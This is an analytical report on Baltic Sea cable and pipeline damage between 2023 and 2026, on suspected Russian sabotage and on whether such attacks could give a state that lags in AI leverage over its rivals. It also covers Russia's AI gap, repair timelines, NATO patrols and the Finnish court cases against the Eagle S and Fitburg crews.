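# Russian sabotage in Europe as leverage over AI infrastructure, compared with nuclear threats

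## What would count as leverage over a rival's AI infrastructure?

Since 2023, ships have damaged cables and pipelines on the bed of the Baltic Sea, and European governments suspect Russia of a wider campaign of arson, parcel bombs, drone flights and attacks on power systems. If they are right, this is sabotage, meaning deliberate damage or disruption, short of open war, by a state or people working for it. Over the same period, the United States and China have pulled ahead in artificial intelligence (AI), which runs on large, fixed and expensive installations. A militarily strong state that is well behind them in AI (an "AI laggard") might try to slow the leaders, or bargain with them, by putting those installations at risk. It could make nuclear threats or use deniable attacks, which a state arranges so that it can plausibly, or at least officially, disown them. Whether sabotage or nuclear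 threats would gain it more depends on how AI is made, where the laggard stands, and what leverage means.

Russia and the United States hold nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and senior Russians describe AI as similarly important. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chief executive of Sberbank, the state-owned bank that develops the GigaChat models, likened AI to a nuclear project in an interview with Fabrichnaya and Bryanski (2025), *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*. He counted Russia among only seven countries with AI of their own. He also believes that early leaders in AI will stay ahead for the rest of the century, and anyone who believes that has reason to worry about a rival's head start.

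### What AI runs on

AI infrastructure means the data centres, chips, electricity supply and communication cables that developers need to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model from large amounts of text, images or other data. Running a model means using it to answer questions or carry out tasks.

The most important chips for AI are accelerators, which carry out many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs many of them. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of accelerators or more for weeks or months. A developer's stock of chips also limits how fast it can learn what works. *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*, from the Russian news outlet Говорит Москва, reports that German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, told a technology conference in 2026 that the winner is now whoever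 can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power.

Data centres house the chips, the cooling that keeps them from overheating, and the internal network that lets thousands of them work as one machine. Power lines and substations supply the electricity, and some sites also have their own generators. The largest AI sites draw as much power as a city. Fibre-optic cables link data centres to one another and to their users. Those on the seabed carry nearly all data traffic between continents.

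Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, gives three reasons why data centres are vulnerable: their size, their fixed locations and the way their systems depend on one another. An average data centre has covered about 100,000 square feet (some 9,300 square metres), while the original plan for one AI campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles. Such sites are hard to hide or defend and slow to rebuild, and even undamaged chips are useless without power or cooling. Martin also notes that the term "data centre" covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and that some sites do both. An attack that stops payments and e-mail across a country may therefore leave its AI development largely unaffected.

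### How far behind Russia is

Martin puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, and credits the estimate to a Kremlin-aligned university. For the figure, Martin links to *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, an article by Sokolov, a military analyst in Kyiv. Sokolov found it on the website of an AI headquarters that the Russian government created in 2023 and that has ties to the Higher School of Economics, a university in Moscow. Both publications therefore rely on the same web page for the estimate, which Sokolov dates to 4 December 2025.

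Sokolov reads the figure as an admission by the state's own technocrats that contradicts the Kremlin's boasts, which gives it some weight. But he reports no method behind it, and it covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. An office whose job is to speed up AI adoption may also have an interest in reporting an alarming gap.

Sberbank's own people estimate a far shorter lag. Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's generative AI work, told the state news service Vesti in October 2026 that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about six months and the best American ones by perhaps twelve (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). Gref also put the lag behind China at six months and said he feared it would persist. Both men work for a company that sells the models in question, so their agreement is weaker evidence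 than it seems.

The long and short estimates may not measure the same thing. Frolov was comparing what models can do, and he thought Russian models were about where the leaders had been at the start of the year. A country can stay fairly close on that measure by using foreign models. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Russian military adapting foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download, and not attempting frontier models of its own. Russia is probably much further behind in what it could build unaided than in what its chatbots can do.

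Observers outside Sberbank are gloomier. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models (quoted in Climateer Investing's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, 2025). The machine-learning author Valery Babushkin told Mironenko, in *How Russia is losing the AI race*, that the country was already "about a generation and a half" behind. At a security conference in September 2026, speakers including the director of AI development at Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, expected the gap to widen for lack of computing power, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*. The figure of three to five years is therefore uncertain and may overstate the gap between models in late 2026. Russia's lag is not in dispute, even at Sberbank, and its causes are better documented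 than its size.

Chips are the first source of leverage, because Russia makes no advanced ones. The supercomputers on which it trains models date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and use older Nvidia parts, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Western sanctions then cut off legal imports, though smugglers still bring in some chips. Sokolov describes a "sovereign" Russian AI computer whose datasheet lists up to twenty Nvidia H200 accelerators, which are banned from export to Russia. Domestic production will not solve the problem soon. Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre chipmaking, which dates from 2011, by 2030, while the leading chipmakers already use 3-nanometre technology (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the best Chinese chips, but a person who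 knew of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive.

Electricity is also short. Vladimir Putin told Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026 that power, grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks in the technological race. He was speaking of the race in general, but The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia's AI industry was already struggling to find the chips and electricity it needed to expand. Engineers have left too. One of Mironenko's sources knew several people in important posts on Yandex's language-model team who had gone abroad, some of them to OpenAI. Russia has little private money to win them back. Its AI companies drew about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion, according to the same Wall Street Journal article, carried by To Vima as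 *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. The AI products Russia does make are used mostly at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, above all the state sector.

Russia still uses AI in its weapons. Sokolov describes drones, built with imported parts, that navigate on their own without satellites. But Russia cannot expect to overtake the leaders in AI by building its own, which gives it a motive to hold them back. It also has less AI infrastructure to lose if attacks go both ways, though the little it has is harder to replace. American companies can order more chips, but Yandex's three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, which Martin says Russia will struggle to replace.

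### Damaging, delaying, deterring and compelling

An attacker may want any of four things from a strike on AI infrastructure, and success at one is little indication of success at the others.

The simplest aim of sabotage is damage, such as a cut cable, a burned substation or ruined chips. Another is delay, which means that the rival finishes its AI work later than it otherwise would have. Damage does not always cause delay, because a developer with spare machines elsewhere may lose a building with little effect on its schedule. A saboteur can achieve either aim without the victim's cooperation, and even without the victim knowing who was responsible.

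Deterrence and compellence both need the victim's cooperation because they are forms of coercion, the use of threats or limited harm to change what another state does. Deterrence aims to stop a rival from starting something. A laggard might warn a leader not to begin training a system of a certain power. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten sabotage to restrain each other's bids for AI dominance. Compellence, a term the American economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, aims to make a rival stop or reverse what it is already doing. The laggard might demand that the leader halt a training run or lift its ban on chip exports.

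Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the target government has to change course in public, often by a deadline. A government that gives way to a deterrent threat only has to refrain from acting, and it can say that it never meant to act. In both cases, the coercer has to offer to withhold the harm if the target complies, because otherwise the target has no reason to.

The example of the chip ban also shows that a laggard could seek two kinds of concession. It might threaten the rival's data centres to make it restrain its AI programme, or to get something else, such as sanctions relief or an end to arms deliveries. The second kind may be easier to grant, since the rival government would not have to give up a technology on which it believes its future depends.

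The war in Ukraine shows that destroying a data centre can do little to make an opponent more compliant. According to Martin, Russia struck Ukrainian data centres, and Ukraine retaliated in October 2026 by sending drones against three that belonged to Yandex. This was not a clear case of a failed threat, because the two countries were already in open war and Martin mentions no Russian demand attached to the strikes.

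Martin, Sokolov and Reuters all write about Russia's weakness in AI, but none reports that Russia has used sabotage to demand a concession over AI. The suspected attacks in Europe are generally attributed to other aims, above all wearing down support for Ukraine. The closest parallel in Martin's article is a threat by Iran's security chief, who openly warned in October 2026 that data centres in the Gulf, and the undersea cables that serve them, would be targets if fighting resumed. That threat concerned a war, not anyone's AI programme. Any account of what sabotage could win for Russia in a contest over AI therefore extrapolates from attacks that had other purposes.

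### Five tests of usable leverage

Usable leverage is the ability to change a rival's conduct at a level of loss and risk that the coercing state will accept. This definition excludes threats that are certain to work but that no sane government would carry out, as well as easy, safe harassment that changes nothing. Five tests follow from it: physical effect on AI work, credibility, the ability to convey a demand, control of escalation, and repeatability. Coercion requires all five to some degree, but a state that wants only to delay its rival can do without credibility and the ability to convey a demand.

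The physical effect of an attack on AI work is best measured by how much training stops, how many users lose service, and for how long, after accounting for repairs and the victim's switch to other sites. Headlines about a severed cable don't show how much computing was lost. The effect also depends on the size of the leader's advantage. Suppose an attack halts all of the leader's AI development for two weeks while the laggard continues. A one-year lead would shrink by about 4 per cent, and a four-year lead by about 1 per cent. Even these figures overstate what one strike would do, because a leading country has several AI developers with many sites, and the others would keep working.

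Leverage requires a credible threat, meaning the rival must believe that the state can carry it out and would choose to. Ability is often easier to show than willingness, which depends on how much the act would harm the state that performs it. Rivals therefore tend to doubt very large threats made over modest stakes. A record of similar acts makes a threat more believable.

A coercer must be able to convey a demand, so that the victim knows who is behind the harm, what they want and what would make it stop. This requires attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack and who ordered it, to succeed at least in part, although a saboteur normally hopes it fails. A government cannot give in to a demand that it has not recognised as one. The coercer could send the demand privately while still denying the attack in public, if the victim believes the private message.

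To have leverage, the coercing state must be able to control escalation, keeping the violence at a level it can tolerate. That depends on its own restraint, on how the victim and its allies respond, and on luck, since a fire meant to destroy a warehouse can kill the people inside. A state that is behind in AI but has a large army may be willing to take more risk than its rival, but it does not control how much the rival will tolerate.

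A successful attack gives little leverage if the victim is sure it won't be repeated, because coercion depends on the threat of future harm. After each attack, the target repairs the damage, posts guards, lays spare cables, arrests the attackers and shares what it learned with its neighbours. The attacker has to find new recruits and weak points faster than its victims can eliminate them. Verbal threats are much easier to repeat, but they lose force each time a deadline passes and nothing happens.

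## What was damaged in the Baltic Sea between 2023 and 2025?

Leverage depends on how much harm an attack does before repairs catch up and how easily it could happen again. The breaks in Baltic cables and pipelines since 2023 provide real figures for both, whatever caused them. Eight NATO countries and Russia border the sea. Some 40 telecommunications cables cross its bed, along with power cables and gas pipelines, and the sea carries 15 per cent of the world's shipping traffic, according to Cyprus Mail's *As sabotage allegations swirl NATO struggles to secure the Baltic Sea* (2024). Its average depth is only about 180 feet (55 metres), and as many as 4,000 ships pass through in a day, according to Himka's *Baltic Sea Undersea Cable Security* (2025).

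Whenever investigators attributed damage to a ship, they suspected that its anchor had caused it. They have reached different conclusions about whether the crews intended the damage.

### The incidents

Most of the dates and ships in the table come from a Reuters list, which Baird Maritime reprinted as *Summary of suspected underwater cable/pipeline sabotage incidents in the Baltic Sea*. *Protecting Critical Undersea Infrastructure in the Baltic Sea* (Burden, 2025) gives repair times and costs for three of the cases, taken from operators' annual reports and official statements. The date the Estlink 2 power cable returned to use comes from a notice by Fingrid, Finland's grid operator, *EstLink 2 electricity transmission link returns to commercial use* (2025). The findings on the Fitburg were made by a Helsinki court and reported in Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle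 ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026). A dash marks missing information.

| Date | Damaged lines | Ship | Effect on users | Repair time and cost | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 October 2023 | Balticconnector gas pipeline (Finland–Estonia); telecom cables from Estonia to Finland and Sweden, and a Russian one | Newnew Polar Bear | Gas came from other sources; Finnish wholesale prices jumped | Pipeline: over six months, about €35 million | Burden; Baird Maritime |
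| 17–18 November 2024 | Telecom cables BCS East-West Interlink (Lithuania–Sweden) and C-Lion1 (Finland–Germany) | Yi Peng 3 | No noticeable change in internet traffic | C-Lion1: quick and cheap | Burden |
| 25 December 2024 | Estlink 2 power cable (Finland–Estonia); four telecom cables | Eagle S | Finland's grid kept working; less power could flow between the two countries | Estlink 2: almost six months, at least €60 million; two of the telecom cables: until early January | Burden; Fingrid |
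| 26 January 2025 | Telecom cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland | Vezhen | — | — | Baird Maritime |
| February 2025 (damage possibly from 26 January) | C-Lion1 again | — | — | — | Baird Maritime |
| 30–31 December 2025 | Two Finland–Estonia telecom cables; an Estonia–Sweden cable | Fitburg (for the Finland–Estonia cables) | — | Court ordered compensation for repairs and inspections | Baird Maritime; Demokraatti |
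| 2 January 2026 | Lithuania–Latvia telecom cable | — | — | — | Baird Maritime |

On the night of 8 October 2023, the Balticconnector's operators noticed its pressure falling fast and closed the valves to stop the leak, according to Offshore Energy's *Balticconnector gas pipeline back in operation following six-month shut-down*. Estonia then drew on a gas store in Latvia, a liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal in Lithuania and a pipeline from Poland. Finland had fewer alternatives and relied on its own LNG terminal at Inkoo. Supplies lasted through a cold winter, but Finland lowered its gas alert level only after the pipeline reopened, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *The supply of gas has been maintained even during the pipeline breakage* (2024). The rupture therefore cost both countries money and reduced their safety margin, but homes still had heat. Insurance covered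 €7.5 million of the repair bill for Gasgrid, the Finnish gas operator.

Burden, citing the Swedish accident inquiry, reports that the Yi Peng 3 dragged an anchor for about 330 kilometres over a day and a half. The two cable breaks were 18 hours and more than 100 nautical miles (about 200 kilometres) apart. Himka reports that Lithuania lost about a fifth of its internet capacity, though consumers hardly noticed. That is compatible with the finding that traffic did not change, because capacity is the maximum a country's cables can carry and other cables had room to spare. Cinia, the Finnish company that owns C-Lion1, already had a contract with a repair firm. The cable must have been repaired within about five weeks, because another anchor damaged it again on Christmas Day.

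On that day the Eagle S, a tanker carrying Russian oil, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged five cables, four of them telecom cables. Two of those four belonged to the Finnish operator Elisa, one belonged to the Chinese company CITIC, and the fourth was C-Lion1. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported no major effect on internet connections, according to heise online's *Before Finland*.

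The Estlink 2 power cable was a greater loss because it can carry 650 megawatts, and without it Estonia could import less electricity from Finland. An Estonian grid official expected household bills to rise, because an earlier outage had raised the cost of power to consumers by about 10 per cent (S&P Global's *EstLink-2 outage likely to impact final Estonian consumers* (2025)). When the cable returned to service in June, Estonian prices moved much closer to Finnish ones, though windy weather also helped, according to ERR News' *Summer's cheaper electricity in Estonia result of Estlink 2 coming back online*. Despite the outage, the Baltic states disconnected their grids from Russia's, as they had long planned.

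A month after the Eagle S incident, the cable between Latvia and Gotland failed. Sweden seized the Vezhen, a Maltese-flagged cargo ship, but a prosecutor later ruled the break accidental. Cinia found a new fault on C-Lion1 in February and concluded it might date from the same day as the Gotland break. If so, C-Lion1 was damaged three times in ten weeks.

The next suspicious case came at the end of 2025. The court found that the cargo ship Fitburg had dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor for about 130 kilometres, over nine telecom and power cables and a gas pipeline, but had damaged only two telecom cables. The judges attributed the limited damage to chance and convicted the captain and the boatswain. The Estonia–Sweden cable had failed a day earlier, but the judgment does not cover it because it is limited to lines that start in Finland.

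The two men must pay €1.9 million in compensation, according to the Russian state media report *Финский суд обязал членов экипажа Fitburg выплатить компенсации в 1,9 млн евро* (Popov, 2026). Elisa will receive part of it, as will Fingrid, Gasgrid and the Estonian grid operator Elering, whose lines were not damaged. The award also covers inspections, so even a near miss can cost an operator money. The total may understate the repair bill, since Popov does not list the Swedish company Arelion, which reported damage to its own Finland–Estonia cable, among the recipients.

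Two days after the Fitburg's seizure, another Arelion cable failed, this one between Šventoji in Lithuania and Liepāja in Latvia. Latvian police boarded a ship in Liepāja but found nothing to link it to the damage.

### How many cables?

The most commonly quoted total, from the maritime analytics firm Windward, is at least 11 Baltic cables damaged or cut between October 2023 and the end of 2025, as reported in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). The true total is probably higher, because officials had already counted at least 11 by January 2025, according to LRT's *Eleven damaged cables in 15 months* (2025), and more cables failed after that. The faults in the table add up to about 15 by the end of 2025, with C-Lion1 counted three times.

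Counting damaged cables also makes the incidents look more frequent than they were. The first 11 faults happened on four occasions, because one anchor can cross several cables in a night. Cable breaks are not unusual, and Burden cites an estimate of 100 to 150 a year worldwide, most of them accidental. Governments were alarmed because so many happened in one small sea in so short a time.

### How an anchor breaks a cable, and how crews mend it

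If a ship keeps moving with its anchor down, the anchor drags through the seabed and can hook a cable that lies on the bottom or just beneath it. A telecom cable is no thicker than a garden hose, and a moving cargo ship can stretch, crush or snap it. A power cable is thicker and more heavily armoured, but it can also break. A dragged anchor doesn't catch everything it crosses, as the Fitburg's route shows, and a damaged cable may keep working for a while before anyone notices a fault.

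Engineers can usually locate a break in a telecom cable from the shore by sending pulses of light down the glass fibres and timing the reflection from the damaged point, which gives its distance. A repair ship then hooks the broken ends and lifts them to the surface. Technicians fuse the fibres to a new length of cable, test the connection and lower the cable back to the seabed. The repair itself takes days, though the crew may first have to wait for a ship or calm weather. Elisa's two cables, broken on Christmas Day, were working again in early January.

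Operators begin the search for a power cable fault in much the same way, but with electrical measurements instead of light. The day after Estlink 2 failed, its operators used such measurements to locate the fault in the undersea part of the cable, on the Finnish side, before anyone had inspected it (ERR News' *EstLink 2 suspected fault location on the bottom of the Gulf*). The repair took far longer. Crews first dug out the damaged section and cut it away. They then tested the remaining cable, sealed the ends and left them on the seabed until the main repair, according to Fingrid's *Preparations for the Repair Work of the EstLink 2 Electricity Transmission Connection* (2025). In May a ship arrived with jointing equipment, test instruments and spare parts, and the crew inserted about a kilometre of new cable.

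That new length of cable needed a joint at each end, and joints take a long time to build. They must withstand high voltage for decades, and a little dirt or moisture in the insulation can ruin them. When Estlink 2 had an ordinary technical fault earlier in 2024, technicians built the joints by hand, around the clock, in a closed tent with controlled humidity (Elering, 2024). In 2025, the crew finished the first joint one week and planned to start the second the following week (ERR News, *Estlink 2 power cable to resume service in late June*).

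Even so, jointing accounts for only a small part of the outage. Fingrid had expected the repair itself to take four to six weeks, but the cable was out of use for almost six months. Most of that time went on planning, preparatory work and getting the right ship and crew to the site. Elering said in ERR News' *Search for Estlink 2 repair ship continues* that the repair time would depend on the extent of the damage and on finding a vessel. The operators already had a spare length of cable, so they did not have to order a new one. The technical fault of 2024 took even longer to fix, more than seven months, and cost over €30 million, so a long outage does not indicate an unusually skilful attack.

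Pipelines are slow to repair for other reasons. The Balticconnector broke at a depth of about 60 metres, and the engineers did all the underwater work with remotely controlled equipment. More than a dozen organisations took part. Elering's *Repairs on Balticconnector have been successfully completed* (2024) reports that the repair took about seven months and that such repairs usually take one to two years. A ruptured pipe also lets in seawater, so the crew has to clean, dry and test it before gas can flow again.

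For a state seeking leverage, repair times matter more than the number of breaks. The damaged telecom cables whose repair times are known were back in service within weeks, and other routes carried their traffic in the meantime. The pipeline and the power cable were out of service for a combined total of about a year, and repairing them cost about €95 million, which is a large expense for a grid company but not for a government. Neither outage left the victims without service, because other suppliers and power lines made up the difference.

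Burden warns that spare capacity has absorbed isolated breaks but might not withstand a sustained or coordinated campaign. No incident so far has combined the loss of several major energy links, so this has not been tested. Estonia's grid operator, Elering (2024), plans for the loss of two important parts of the Baltic power system at once, such as Estlink 2 and the link between Lithuania and Sweden, and says it could keep the system running. The outcome of losing more than two is less certain, and repairs would take longer if several operators needed the same few ships, crews and spare parts.

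### Patrols and repair kits

NATO stepped up air and sea patrols after the Balticconnector rupture and set up a centre for the security of undersea infrastructure. After the Eagle S incident, it launched Baltic Sentry on 14 January 2025, an operation that brings frigates, patrol aircraft and naval drones to the Baltic to watch over cables and pipelines.

A separate system, Nordic Warden, started the same month under the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries. It uses AI to combine several kinds of data, including the position signals that most large ships must broadcast. It monitors ships near seabed infrastructure, particularly Russia's shadow fleet, the ageing tankers used to evade sanctions on Russian oil. If a ship behaves oddly, the system warns the group's members and NATO.

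Governments have become quicker to act. In 2023 the Newnew Polar Bear ignored calls from the Finnish authorities and sailed away. A year later, a Danish patrol ship followed the Yi Peng 3 until it anchored in international waters, where it stayed for more than a month. Finnish officers boarded the Eagle S within hours, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Tensions Under the Baltic Sea*. They acted even faster with the Fitburg, catching the ship with its anchor on the seabed.

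The court found that the Fitburg kept dragging its anchor for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first contacted it. Demokraatti reports that those authorities spotted the ship, and does not mention Baltic Sentry or Nordic Warden. National coastguards and police may have contributed as much to the improvement as the new operations did.

It is harder to tell whether the patrols deter anyone. In July 2025 Himka judged that Baltic Sentry was already working, because no suspicious cable incident had occurred since its launch. The Gotland cable had broken 12 days after the launch, though Sweden later ruled that an accident. The next incident came at the end of December, about 11 months later. But before the patrols began, 13 months passed between the Balticconnector rupture and the Yi Peng 3 incident. With so few events, an 11-month gap could easily be luck.

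Windward counted 526 vessels "drifting", or moving slowly over or near seabed infrastructure, in the Baltic in 2025, 5 per cent fewer than the year before. In the North Sea the number rose by 52 per cent, to 13,079. These figures may also mean that the Baltic has become less inviting and that some of the activity has moved elsewhere. But the Baltic fall amounts to fewer than 30 ships, drifting is legal in international waters, and ships may slow down for many innocent reasons.

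The European Union has concentrated on faster repairs. It published an action plan on cable security in February 2025 and has allocated €533 million to submarine cables for 2024 to 2027. By June 2026 it had awarded €186 million of this (The Brussels Times, *EU goes for €46m push to secure undersea cables amid growing vulnerabilities*, 2026). Much of the money is for new cables, which add spare routes. In February 2026 the European Commission set aside €60 million for repair equipment and €20 million for tools that monitor cables and detect damage (EU Blue Economy Observatory, *€347 million to protect Europe's submarine cables*, 2026). It also put up €5.8 million for the first two regional cable hubs, one in the Baltic and one in the Mediterranean (Magenta, 2026).

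Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency leads the first repair project, Merikarhu, with Swedish and Estonian partners. The EU is paying €9.55 million of the project's budget of about €19 million. The partners will buy kits that can turn at least one suitable ship into a cable repair vessel. Ports or shipyards will store the kits, and crews must be able to install them within three days of the ship's arrival, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU funds cable preparedness in the Baltic Sea* (2026).

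Merikarhu is meant for a crisis when commercial repair ships are unavailable or cannot work safely in the Baltic. It could shorten the wait for a vessel, which took up part of the Estlink 2 outage, but it would not speed up building the joints. Reigo Kebja, a member of Elering's management, acknowledges that repairs will still take time. The EU signed the grant only on 13 November 2026, so the kits have not yet been used on a broken cable.

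## Was the cable damage deliberate, and was Russia behind it?

Calling a broken cable Russian sabotage means claiming that a particular ship broke it, that someone on board meant to, and that the Russian state arranged it. Investigators can use position signals and marks on the seabed to link a ship to a break within days. To prove intent, they have to establish what the crew knew and did, so they need access to the ship, its records and its crew. Evidence that the Russian state arranged the damage may be in payments, messages or testimony that never leave Russia.

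The table shows how far investigators and courts had got with each claim by early December 2026.

| Incident | Did the ship do it? | Did the crew mean it? | Did a state order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear, October 2023 | Yes, as China accepts | Disputed | Not established |
| Yi Peng 3, November 2024 | Very probably | Swedish investigators could not tell | Not established |
| Eagle S, December 2024 | Yes, undisputed in court | No ruling; prosecutors allege wilful neglect | Not alleged |
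| Vezhen, January 2025 | Yes | No, according to a Swedish prosecutor | No |
| Fitburg, December 2025 | Yes, according to a Finnish court | Yes, but the captain plans to appeal | No reported finding |
| Lithuania–Latvia cable, January 2026 | No ship identified | — | — |

China has acknowledged that the Newnew Polar Bear, a container ship registered in Hong Kong, broke the Balticconnector pipeline, but it blames a storm. Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain with criminal damage in 2025. Swedish accident investigators boarded the Yi Peng 3 while it was anchored, though Chinese officials ran the visit. The investigators could not determine whether the crew had released the anchor on purpose or failed to secure it.

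### The case for accident

Ships often break cables by accident. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of faults worldwide to fishing and anchoring. Burden estimates that there are 100 to 150 faults worldwide each year. About 40 of the roughly 600 telecom cable systems in service or planned cross the Baltic, so if every cable ran the same risk, that sea would have roughly seven to ten faults a year. The incidents there between October 2023 and the end of 2025 come to about six telecom faults a year.

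That comparison is crude. Baltic cables are short, so if risk depended on length, the expected number of faults would be far lower. But anchors and nets can reach a Baltic cable along its whole length, while they can reach an ocean cable only near its ends. The count of six faults a year also omits any that operators repaired without publicity. It is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, though it does not rule sabotage out.

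The Eagle S shows how an anchor can fall without anyone releasing it. According to the prosecutors' indictment, included in the *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), the brake on the anchor winch was worn out, and the latch meant to hold the chain no longer gripped properly. Someone had tied the latch down with a fitting too weak for the load, and a corroded pin held the fitting in place. The crew had also fastened a rusted safety cable to the wrong part of the winch. The court concluded that the anchor fell because its securing mechanism broke.

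Sanctions may have made such accidents more common. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* that Russia's shadow fleet has grown to as many as 1,000 ageing ships. If poor maintenance caused the damage, Russia bears some responsibility for it without having ordered it. But this explains only part of the record, because the Eagle S is the only tanker in the table, and the others were cargo or container ships.

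A Swedish prosecutor attributed the cable break involving the Vezhen to bad weather, deficient equipment and poor seamanship. The company that managed the Eagle S's crew later submitted a Reuters article about that finding as evidence in Helsinki. Weather may have contributed to other cases too. Every incident in the table happened between October and January, when Baltic storms are frequent, although rough weather would also give a saboteur good cover.

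Officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas told Alexander Martin that their governments were increasingly confident the breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. These officials may have seen intelligence that no court has, which gives their view some weight. But Martin does not name them or describe their evidence, and he wrote ten weeks before the Fitburg verdict. Governments may also prefer to call a break an accident, because if they call it an attack they must decide how to respond.

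### The case against accident

The timing is suspicious. In gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026), Reuters dates the Baltic incidents from 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Yet the best-known case of that year, the bombing of the Nord Stream gas pipelines, does not support the idea of a single Russian campaign, since German prosecutors blame a group of Ukrainians. The anchor incidents began in October 2023. Three of them fell within ten weeks in the winter of 2024–25, which is striking, but with so few events, chance and bad weather could produce such a cluster.

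A long anchor drag is good evidence that a crew knew or should have known what was happening. The Eagle S pulled an anchor weighing more than ten tonnes for about 90 kilometres, and the Fitburg and Yi Peng 3 dragged theirs further. A dragging anchor slows a ship, and the Eagle S's speed and engine revolutions dropped markedly. A competent crew would look for the cause. The second officer's defence was that the chief engineer had diagnosed a mechanical problem and that the weather had also slowed the ship. A long drag is weaker evidence of a plan, because sailors may also keep going out of incompetence or fear of blame.

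The ships' routes are weaker evidence of Russian involvement than they seem. The Eagle S had left the Russian port of Ust-Luga, and the Fitburg had left St Petersburg. Both ports are towards the eastern end of the Gulf of Finland, and the cables between Finland and Estonia run north to south across it. Ships sailing between these ports and the rest of the Baltic must cross the cables, so they would often be among the suspects even if every break were an accident.

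### Who may prosecute a crew?

Both ships in the Finnish court cases damaged cables outside Finland's territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The Eagle S was in Finland's exclusive economic zone, the sea up to 200 nautical miles out, where the coastal state has resource rights but limited power over foreign ships. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets these rules, and its Article 58 extends many high-seas rules to this zone, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains.

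Under Article 92, only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, normally has jurisdiction over it on the high seas. Article 113 requires every state to make it a crime for its ships, or people under its jurisdiction, to break a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. The system works badly when a flag state registers ships for foreign owners and takes little interest in what they do.

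The Finnish cases depended on Article 97. After a collision "or any other incident of navigation", only the flag state or a sailor's own country may prosecute the crew. Other states may not detain the ship, even to investigate. Article 97 was a reaction to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which an international court allowed Turkey to try a French officer over a collision on the high seas. The rule protects sailors from being tried by whichever country is near the accident.

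If a cable break counts as an incident of navigation, a saboteur who makes the damage look accidental gains that legal protection as well as an excuse. The coastal state then cannot hold the trial that might show whether the break was an accident.

### The Eagle S: a case without a verdict on guilt

The anchor of the Cook Islands-flagged ship Eagle S damaged the Estlink 2 power cable at about 12.26 pm on 25 December 2024. At 3.20 pm the Finnish authorities asked the crew about the ship's anchors, and two officers wrongly replied that both were up and secured. The ship sailed on and damaged four telecom cables between 6.04 and 6.44 pm. The crew raised the anchor chain a few minutes later, on Finnish orders. EJIL: Talk! reports that the authorities then urged the crew to enter territorial waters, where Finnish forces boarded the ship.

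Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, but did not allege that they set out to cut cables or acted on anyone's orders. They argued that the three had intentionally neglected their duties, because they must have thought the worn equipment was certain or at least likely to fail. Under Finnish law, people can intend a result without aiming at it if they consider it certain or quite probable. All three denied wrongdoing. The first officer said he had answered the authorities in good faith, since nobody had lowered the anchor during the voyage.

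Finnish investigators had the ship, its crew, its voyage data recorder, radio conversations and WhatsApp messages, far more than the Swedes could examine on the Yi Peng 3. The absence of any allegation about orders, or any charge that pointed to Moscow, is therefore informative. A careful planner might have left nothing incriminating on board, but the case gives no positive support to the theory of a Russian order.

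On 3 October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the men were guilty. The judges accepted that the damage had caused very serious economic loss in Finland, which was enough to bring some of the charges under Finnish law. They did not think Article 92 prevented prosecution, because it applies to ships and not to the people aboard them. But they treated the anchor's fall and dragging as an incident of navigation, so only the Cook Islands or the officers' home countries, Georgia and India, could prosecute.

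Henrik Ringbom, a maritime lawyer and professor at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, warned that ships with an indifferent flag state could now keep breaking cables without consequences. The prosecutor and the cable's owners, Fingrid and Elering, appealed, according to Demokraatti's *Hovioikeus* (2026).

The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling on 27 August 2026. The judges accepted that the anchor's initial fall could have been an accident, which Finland could not prosecute. But they held that the officers could no longer rely on the protection for accidents after they gave the authorities a false answer and sailed on for more than three hours, Alexander Martin reports. The judges also held that the alleged crimes took place in Finland, because the damage affected the country's power and telecommunications.

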